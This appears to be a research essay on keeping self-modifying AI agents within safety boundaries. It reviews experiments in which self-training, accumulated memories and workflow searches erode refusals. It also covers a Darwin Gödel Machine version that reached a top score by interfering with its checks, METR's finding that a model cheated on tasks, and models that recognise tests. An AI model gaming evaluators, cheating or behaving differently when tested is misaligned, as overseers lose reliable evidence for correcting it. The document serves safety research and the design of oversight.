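| Ask about logs too | Worse, because it interrupts users over clutter | Better, because logs matter | Better |
| Never ask | Worse, because users may lose important files | Better, because work goes faster | Worse |

A gate that preserves the old values rejects both changes, including the one that is a real improvement. Requiring a proof does not help, because the assistant could correctly prove that asking about logs would serve its current goal less well. A gate that uses the new values accepts both changes, along with any other change that would make the assistant approve of the result. Gumbau Mezquita similarly points out that if a safety criterion changed to match whatever the system did, every system would pass.

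In this example, only the users' values separate the good change from the bad one. But other users might prefer an assistant that never interrupts them, and people who never use the assistant may also depend on the files it deletes. Outsiders can be wrong too, as the developers who wrote the original instructions were about the logs.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the standard fixed while the gate judges a change, and let people revise the standard separately. The Red Queen Gödel Machine similarly freezes an evaluator for part of a search and replaces it only if a challenger agrees more closely with fixed labels. But someone has to choose those labels, and a mistake in them can affect every later evaluator. People can check one standard against another, but eventually they have to rely on a judgement they have not checked in this way.

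This problem affects cautious boundaries as much as perfect ones. It does not make them impossible, but developers must choose a standard before they can count a gate's false acceptances. More testing will not settle a disagreement about the standard.

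## Whether self-improvement erodes safety in experiments

Once people have chosen a standard of safety, they can run experiments to see whether changes made for usefulness tend to reduce safety. A gate that mostly measures usefulness may be good enough if such changes rarely do, but it needs separate safety checks if they often do. If usefulness and safety really conflict, people will have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

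Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and say they provided the first systematic evidence for it. They looked for it in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

### Four routes to misevolution

To test changes to weights, Shao and colleagues used Absolute-Zero, in which a language model writes its own coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. A Python program checks the answers. The researchers gave three sets of harmful requests to four models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. The share of safe answers fell in all twelve comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. When they tracked two of the smaller models over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

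One of these drops, 4.5 points on a set of 400 requests, represents only 18 requests and could be due to chance, but that is a much less likely explanation for drops in all twelve cases. A bigger concern is that two of the four models started as base models, which developers have not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. A base model's answer can be marked "safe" just because it is useless, so part of the drop may only reflect more useful answers.

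The largest loss of safety came from memory. SE-Agent, a coding agent that ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and condensed what it learned into strategies. Its weights did not change, but with those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. It produced working malicious code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

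Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved steadily until round 60 and then became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories themselves. One medical agent, whose records favoured reassurance, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several leading models chose actions that harmed users or businesses in more than 60% of these cases, and none did so without the memories. Because people wrote the memories, this test shows how easily a bad record can mislead an agent but gives little evidence of how often agents build up such records on their own.

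The researchers used AFlow for the workflow. It searches for the arrangement of steps that solves the most coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement had the model write three independent answers and then choose one. Refusals of the malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the model was the same. Choosing among three answers could account for most of this fall. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always chose an attempt over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three answers were refusals, or 4.8% of the time. The three answers are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a system can become less safe without the model itself becoming less likely to refuse.

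The evidence on tools is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive designed to overwrite system files. The models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But the main results include no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so they don't show that reusing a tool made unsafe behavior more likely. In a further test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the most careful model refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time. This test measures vulnerability to an attacker, but misevolution can happen without one.

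Shao and colleagues also tried simple fixes for all four routes. The table shows the three for which they had measured safety before the agent changed.

| Route | Measure | Before | After | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7-billion base model) | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

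For the weights, a short round of safety training recovered about 72% of the loss in safety. For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, they told the selection step to pay attention to safety. These two instructions recovered only about a quarter of the loss. For tools, the researchers told the models to assess a project's safety before turning it into a tool. The most careful model then refused 69.0% of the projects with hidden malicious code, up from 7.3%. The researchers also suggested checks for tools that agents write themselves, but did not test them. A longer search might have found better fixes, so these results do not show the most that safeguards can achieve.

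### The SEAgent figure

The most widely repeated figure from this research concerns SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and is a different system from SE-Agent. One part of the system sets practice tasks that become harder as the agent improves, and the agent trains on its successes and failures. After this training, its rate of unsafe completions on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, repeats the figure as the only case involving an agent that works through a screen, and leaves open whether autonomy and safety have to trade off.

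The figure comes from an appendix to Shao and colleagues' paper. They compared the trained model released by SEAgent's developers with UI-TARS-7B-DPO, the model its training started from. They used 140 of the benchmark's 492 tasks, in ten categories, and applied fixed rules to determine whether the agent had completed each unsafe action.

The change varied greatly between categories. The rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and from 60.0% to 91.7% on multimedia tasks. On tasks with captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. In one multimedia task, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but the trained agent started editing the video.

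With about 140 tasks for each version, the overall rise of 15.8 points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so an increase is likely but its size is uncertain. Neither 39.5% nor 55.3% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 140, which suggests that some tasks went unscored. The comparison also covers only one training run of a model with 7 billion parameters. It is good evidence that self-training can make an agent less safe, but it is not a reliable guide to how much less safe the next agent will become.

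### Experience from harmless tasks

An agent might become less safe simply because its prompt is longer, since long prompts can distract a model from its instructions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful tasks. The weights of the seven underlying models never changed.

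In one set of experiments, the agents took their memories from a fixed collection of past work. The share of harmful tasks they carried out rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three tests, by between 1.8 and 14 points. In another set, the agents used ReasoningBank and kept adding memories as they worked. As a control in this set, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system's instructions by the same amount, using description that contained no experience. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that five of the models carried out in a web browser.

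| Model | No memories | Memories from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

In simulated households, memories again raised the rate for all five models, while the longer instructions changed it by at most 3.3 points, up or down. The content of the memories therefore matters much more than their length. Giving GPT-4o more memories at a time made it even less safe, although each memory was harmless. No model returned to its starting level of safety as it gained experience, and safety kept falling in longer runs.

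Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most followed one of two patterns. Some memories described an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. Others gave a general routine, such as opening a container and placing something inside, which the agent then followed for a harmful purpose. Memories of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but include few examples of when to stop.

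The remaining cases had a less worrying cause. Some agents had failed to carry out a harmful task only because they wrote their commands in the wrong format. They then learned the correct format from the memories, but did not become less cautious. In the household tests, this accounted for 18% to 39% of the cases where safety was lost, depending on the model.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, but the loss of safety has also appeared in newer ones. *SEABench* (2026) repeated the comparison with three later models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. In all but one comparison, agents that had learned from experience completed more tasks than agents that had not. With every model, the agents that had learned also had safety failures that the researchers attributed to the learning.

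The benchmark's chart shows agents without experience as perfectly safe because the researchers counted a failure only if the agent without experience had stayed safe on the same task. The chart therefore shows that learning can cause failures, but omits any that learning prevented. The tasks also come from a stress test that searches for failures, so the results do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

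It is also unclear whether the agents became less careful, because an agent that gets further into its tasks has more chances to do something unsafe. The harm to users is the same either way, but it needs a different remedy if the agents are as careful as before.

### Small changes with wide effects

A gate that checks only the behaviour a change was meant to affect relies on other behaviour staying much the same. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an exception, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code.

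In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a paper on controlling models from within, researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The effect can also appear when training adjusts relatively few numbers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments that produced it with a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two lists of numbers to a matrix of weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, whereas the matrix has nearly 17 million. Limiting how many numbers a system may adjust would therefore give little protection.

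The certified region limits how far the weights move, not how many of them move, so this does not refute it. A rank-1 adapter can still move a model a long way. But if a short move can have such wide effects, the sensitivity L must be large and the safe radius m/L small. The certificate would still be valid, but it would allow only very small changes to the weights.

Later attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. In that paper's first experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in length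 between the good and bad responses. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or cut-off. It also distinguishes a loss of refusals, where a model helps with a harmful request, from emergent misalignment, a more worrying change where a model volunteers harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. Most of Shao and colleagues' tests of weights measure responses to harmful requests, so their results are not evidence that self-training causes emergent misalignment.

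The experiments are also limited as evidence about self-modifying systems because people chose the bad training data. A coding assistant that trains on its own work would normally keep the sessions that succeeded, but some of those successes may be unsafe. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) shows that agents can save an unsafe success as a skill and reuse it later. If the coding assistant trained on programs that passed every test but left security holes, its training data would start to look like Betley and colleagues'. Their experiments don't show how many such programs it would take to produce the same effect, or whether the good examples around them would cancel it.

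The possibility that narrow training has effects far from its subject does carry over, so developers can't assume that a coding update leaves other behaviour unchanged. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before training can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. Developers might use such predictions to decide which questions to test most heavily. They would still need to run the tests, because predictions that are right on average can be wrong about an important case.

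### Cases where safety held or returned

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) makes the clearest claim that useful training can leave safety intact. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The paper reports that this training improved reasoning without reducing safety, and offers a theoretical explanation.

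Both this method and Absolute-Zero reward answers that a program has checked, but they differ in who sets the problems, and perhaps in how safe the models were to begin with. These differences may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. An experiment that held the starting model and the reward fixed, and changed only whether people or the model wrote the problems, could show whether self-direction erodes safety. Without such an experiment, the positive result shows that training with a reward that ignores safety need not destroy it, but not that a system choosing its own training would remain safe.

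Other work has restored safety after it was lost, or kept the loss from spreading. *Practice Makes Unsafe* tested two safeguards that cover skills from when an agent writes them to when it reuses them. SafeEvolve blocks the spread of unsafe skills, and SafeEvolve-Up keeps the agent nearly as useful as one without the safeguard. This is the most encouraging result for people who want agents to keep learning, because it suggests that a better filter can avoid much of the loss of usefulness.

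Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, with less success. They added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. When that experience consisted of refusals, the agents carried out far fewer harmful tasks than they otherwise would have, but they also completed fewer harmless ones, apparently because they had begun refusing too often. When it consisted of successful harmful actions, the agents kept becoming less safe. A mixture of the two still protected safety, but it reduced the agents' usefulness about as much as refusals alone did.

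A stricter gate has a comparable drawback. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The damage occurred mainly in a few of the agents' development paths, so an agent could lose important abilities even as average performance rose. Developers who run many copies of an agent need to examine the worst copies as well as the average.

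A repair can also restore one aspect of safety while leaving another damaged. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers tried to undo the harm by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. They took the pattern from the original, aligned model. Steering raised the honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above its original 56.3%, but between 20.8% and 24.2% of answers to open-ended questions were still misaligned. A gate that relied on the honesty test would therefore have rated the steered model above the original.

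Some repairs hide bad behaviour more than they remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work on three safeguards used in practice. All three reduced misaligned behaviour, but what remained could appear in response to particular cues, some of them harmless. Stopping the training early removed the problem in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. Developers therefore need to test a repaired model in settings unlike the ones they used to make the repair.

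### Three explanations for the loss

The losses have at least three possible explanations: the feedback may leave safety out, the system may apply good experience too widely, or usefulness and safety may really conflict. Each explanation calls for a different kind of boundary, and more than one can apply to the same agent.

If feedback causes the problem, adding safety to the score should fix it. The AFlow experiment fits this explanation well because its search rewarded only working code. Similarly, the refund agent learned from customers' ratings, which did not count the cost to the business. Chen and colleagues treat selection that omits constraints as a possible cause of drift, but stress that this does not make safety and usefulness opposites. The results with verifiable rewards suggest that omitting constraints is not always enough to cause harm.

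AFlow's new workflow would have met a requirement for proof or statistical evidence that it solves more coding problems, and preventing changes to the evaluator would have preserved the mistake. Whichever boundary developers choose, they need a separate requirement that the system refuse malicious requests, just as they need one that the coding assistant ask before deleting.

Overgeneralised experience can cause harm even when the feedback on each harmless task is accurate, because the agent reuses the lesson elsewhere. The best evidence for this explanation is Zhao and colleagues' control, in which removing the memories while keeping the prompt just as long removed nearly all the loss of safety. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to treat memories as references also helped, which would be hard to explain if the memories played no part in the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management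 Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how overgeneralisation can combine with faulty feedback when an agent stores highly rated interactions, then retrieves them for new situations that only look similar.

Approving memories one at a time would not have prevented the loss of safety, because each memory was harmless and the damage grew with their number. A rule that ties each lesson to its original setting, like Chen and colleagues' transition test, addresses the cause more directly. Behavioural tests can also help if they include tasks unlike those the agent learned from. A capacity limit would probably not have helped, since the agents became less safe with only a few memories in their prompts. The agents may still have been easy to correct, because adding refusals quickly changed their behaviour, though it also made them refuse too much.

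The hardest case to deal with would be a real conflict, in which no available change could make the system more useful without making it less safe. The fall in useful work after Zhao and colleagues added refusals looks like such a conflict, but the memory may have been too crude to limit refusals to the cases where they apply. SafeEvolve-Up gave up little usefulness, which also suggests that the conflict can be avoided. The cases in which memories repaired an agent's command format show a narrower conflict, because any improvement in an agent's general competence also makes it better at the harmful tasks it is willing to do.

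To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to measure willingness and competence separately and compare several safeguards at the same level of usefulness. Suppose the coding assistant completes 70% of harmless tasks and 10% of harmful ones before it learns from experience, and 80% and 20% afterwards. If a better filter reduces harmful completions to 10% while keeping harmless ones at 80%, the loss of safety was avoidable. If every filter tested that achieves this reduction also lowers harmless completions to 70%, a conflict between safety and usefulness becomes more plausible, though someone may yet find a better filter. Testing whether the assistant refuses harmful tasks it is already competent to do would show whether its caution had changed.

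Developers could still set a boundary even if the conflict were real. They could refuse any change that raised harmful completions above 10% and accept that the assistant would stay at 70%.

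## Whether the system can be kept from influencing its own gate

A rule that rejects any change raising harmful completions above 10% works only while the gate measures those completions correctly. Every boundary similarly depends on someone or something to check the proof, calculate the capacity, score the tests or compare the edited files with the protected ones. A self-modifying system keeps the changes that pass, so a change that distorts these checks can survive even if it doesn't improve the system. This can happen without the system intending it, because selection by score favours any change that raises the score.

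### A guard for the guard

If a system can change its gate, something has to judge that change too. Suppose the gate lets the coding assistant's rate of asking before deletion fall by at most 2 percentage points per change, and the assistant proposes raising this limit to 30 points. The proposal doesn't alter how the assistant handles files, so a trial finds no loss and the gate accepts it. The next change can then lower the rate of asking by 30 points. A second gate could judge edits to the first, but if the system could change the second gate too, a third would be needed, as with the supervisors in Gumbau Mezquita's argument.

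Zhang and colleagues faced a similar regress when they designed Hyperagents. A fixed improver limits what a system can become, and putting another improver above it only moves the limit up a level. They solved this by letting the improver rewrite itself. The same solution doesn't work for a gate, because a bad gate can rate worse agents as better. When an improver is bad, a fixed evaluation will expose the worse agents it produces.

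Wang and colleagues give a capacity guarantee that holds only if the gate keeps its integrity, and they name three ways to protect the gate. Developers can make it unchangeable, enforce it from outside the system, or require every change to it to preserve the same limit. The researchers say they have not fully solved the regress, and they do not compare the drawbacks of the three methods.

A gate that nobody can change ends the regress, but like a frozen supervisor, it keeps any flaws it already has, such as having no test for unannounced deletions.

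Outside enforcement lets people correct such mistakes. The gate runs on a machine that the system cannot write to, and only the developers can revise the gate. The regress then ends with people, who have to maintain the gate and examine each revision but may approve revisions without reading them. They also depend on what the system shows them, so the system can still influence the gate through a misleading report.

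The third answer, which Wang and colleagues consider the natural one in their framework, lets the gate improve. But a check on a new gate has to cover everything that gate might later accept, which is much harder than checking one change to the assistant. Mistakes also matter more, because once a harmful edit to the gate gets through, every later decision comes from a faulty gate. If the check misses 1% of harmful edits and its errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 gets through. A rule that permits only stricter tolerances would be easy to check, but developers could never loosen one that proved too strict, and the gate might end up rejecting nearly everything. The limit itself also stays fixed, even if it was wrong from the start.

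Outside enforcement is the most practical of the three for current systems because it needs no proof about future gates and allows correction. It works best when the system also cannot influence the evidence the gate receives.

### A score that rose without the improvement

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program, including its tools and workflow. Its language model stays frozen, and the agent cannot change the benchmark, the archive of earlier versions or the rule for choosing which version to build on. In each round, a version from the archive reads logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. Any new version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower, because a weaker version may lead to a better one later.

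After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, up from 20.0%. In a separate run, the success rate on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself more precise editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Neither benchmark measures refusals, so neither would have revealed a drop in refusals like the one that followed a similar workflow change in AFlow.

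In a side experiment, the researchers had the system work on a fault in its language model, which sometimes reported results from tools it had never run. Automatic checks on three tasks gave each version a score from 0 to 2. One version scored 1.67 by making real progress. Another scored 2 after only two modifications but still had the fault. Its edit had affected what the checks could detect, although it had been instructed to leave that part of the program alone.

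A gate that kept the highest score would therefore have kept a version that solved nothing over one that had made progress. The checks had not changed, and the agent could not see them while modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues report that such cases were more frequent when the checks were visible, but they give no rates. Hiding the checks seems to have reduced these cases without eliminating them. Wei and colleagues likewise warn that protecting the final assessment does not prevent a system from gaming it.

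This is one case from a small experiment, and the researchers found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents. But it shows that a gate can become unreliable without any change to its code. The gate has to collect its evidence through a channel the system cannot alter, and instructing the system not to alter it is weak protection.

### Overfitting and interference

A score can also be too high because of overfitting, where a system adapts to the particular tasks in a test without interfering with the measurement. During the Polyglot run, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose 24 points on a fixed set of 50 tasks, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, chance could explain a difference of this size, and choosing the highest scorer among many versions tends to exaggerate its ability.

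However, much of the improvement was real. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot's tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, even though it had never developed on Polyglot. The agent that had developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench's tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

Developers can distinguish these problems by measuring a new version in several ways. For example, the coding assistant might succeed on 70% of tasks before a change, and its score on a visible test might rise to 80% afterward.

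| What has happened | Visible test | Fresh tasks, same evaluator | Fresh tasks, separate evaluator | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real improvement | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overfitting to the test | 80% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Interference with the evaluator | 80% | 80% | 71% | 71% |
| Different behaviour during tests | 80% | 80% | 80% | 71% |

Fresh tasks expose overfitting, but they don't help if the evaluator gives false readings. A separate evaluator can expose false readings, provided the system's change to itself hasn't affected that evaluator too. Neither check will reveal a system that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, so developers also need evidence from ordinary use or from inside the system. A system can have more than one of these problems at once, and differences in the results may be too small to measure without many tasks.

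Interference may be deliberate, or it may result from trying many edits and keeping whichever scores best. Either way, the first response should be to reject the change and repair the measurement. Intention matters more for what developers do next, because a system that interfered deliberately may do so again in another way, and its earlier test results become less trustworthy.

### When a measurement depends on honest performance

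The evaluation organisation METR had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure.

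METR (2026) estimates about 11.3 hours for Sol under that rule, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. According to R&D World, leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated, though METR thinks prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

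Developers who used a test like METR's as a self-modification gate would also have to choose how to score cheating. METR's own test was not such a gate, since Sol was not proposing changes to itself and the result did not decide which version would come next. By METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. A gate with Mythos as its reference system would have rejected Sol under that rule and accepted it if cheating counted as success. Developers therefore need to decide how to treat cheating before they see the results. They also need to record it separately, because scoring it as an ordinary failure hides the fact that the system cheated, which matters for safety. None of these rules corrects for cheating that the evaluators miss.

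Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported a related problem in September 2025. In an experimental training run, signs that a model recognized it was being tested (evaluation awareness) rose from 2% to 20.6%. This experiment did not test a self-modification gate either, and a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

If recognizing a test did change behaviour, however, the gate could register greater test awareness as greater safety. Suppose the coding assistant always asks before deleting when it recognizes a test, and otherwise fails to ask in 10% of cases. If it recognized 2% of tests, the measured failure rate would be 9.8%. If it recognized 20.6%, the measured rate would be about 7.9%, an apparent improvement of nearly 2 points, although users would still experience a 10% failure rate. If it recognized 90%, the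 measured rate would be only 1%.

### Fresh tests, separate evaluators and other evidence

A test stops being independent when its results guide later proposals, even if its contents stay secret. Wei and colleagues cite two systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, whose searches reuse the same tasks to screen successive candidates. They recommend either new tasks for each decision or statistical methods designed for repeated use of one test. At 1,000 tasks per decision, the first option would require 100,000 new tasks for 100 decisions.

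Access controls also have to keep the tests secret. Some of Sol's cheating involved obtaining information about hidden tests. In the Hyperagents experiments, neither the task agent nor the meta agent had access to the final test tasks, so neither could copy from them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agents could still game the scores that guide the search. A gate that relies only on those scores can choose the wrong version, and the final test will reveal the mistake only afterwards.

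Separate evaluators address a different error, the gap between what an evaluator rewards and what people want. Wei and colleagues add this gap to the test that earlier required the coding assistant to gain 9.6 points. A change passes if

measured gain > √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m) + 2η

Here K is the number of candidates per round, T is the number of rounds, δ is the permitted chance of error, m is the number of fresh tasks per round, and η is the largest difference between the evaluator's average score for any version and that version's correct score. The formula includes 2η because the evaluator might overrate the candidate and underrate the current system. If η is 2 points, the gain the assistant needs rises from 9.6 to 13.6 points.

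More tasks shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. To estimate η, developers need executable checks or independent human assessments, and they must repeat them whenever they change the evaluator. Otherwise, Wei and colleagues say, the guarantee applies only to the evaluator's own measure. A second evaluator adds little if it shares the first one's errors. For example, two copies of the same language model might both accept a confident but false report that the assistant asked before deleting.

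Developers can also inspect a system's edits directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine records every edit, so people can trace a suspicious score to the modification behind it. For software, a gate can flag any edit that affects the records the gate relies on, even if the candidate's behaviour looks perfect. This check would have drawn attention to the false success in the side experiment.

This is harder for weights, because edits to them have no readable description. A model's written reasoning may help, and R&D World reports that METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning. But reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. If a gate rejected candidates based on their reasoning, repeated selection could favour reasoning that merely looks acceptable. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some evidence for audits and not using it to choose between versions.

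### Whether an evaluator can stay fixed

Keeping an evaluator fixed makes versions comparable and removes one way for the system to interfere with its own evaluation. In the Hyperagents experiments, the researchers kept evaluation fixed for stability and safety. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation may have been one reason.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as a system improves. Once two versions solve every task, their scores cannot show which is better or whether one has become less careful on harder work. METR's test has a similar limit because its tasks take people no more than about a day, so an estimate above 270 hours is far outside its reliable range. A more capable system may also find weaknesses in an evaluator that earlier versions could not exploit.

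Letting a system revise how its versions are selected has had mixed results. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let Hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing which version to build on, starting from random choice. The final agents averaged 0.491 on two kinds of task, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with a human-designed rule. The differences were not statistically significant. The evaluation stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system could safely revise its own gate.

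Another Hyperagents run improved an evaluator, an automatic grader for Olympiad mathematics. Its agreement with expert grades rose from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark and from 67.0% to 70.0% on held-out problems. The new grader was better at recognizing partly correct solutions, but the share of fully correct solutions it recognized fell 6 points from 91.7%. As a gate for a system that writes proofs, it would reject more fully correct proofs than the old grader, despite its better average. An evaluator therefore needs the same protection against hidden losses as any other candidate.

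Developers can add harder tests from outside the system while keeping the old ones for behaviour that should never change, such as asking before it deletes anything. When they replace an evaluator, they can run the old and new ones on the same versions of the system for a time and investigate any disagreements.

This approach depends on people being able to tell which evaluator is right. Experts can grade Olympiad solutions, so developers can test a new grader against the experts' grades. For work that no expert can assess, developers would have no reliable labels for testing a new evaluator. They could either accept only changes whose effects they can still check, and lose some useful changes, or rely on an evaluator whose errors they cannot measure.
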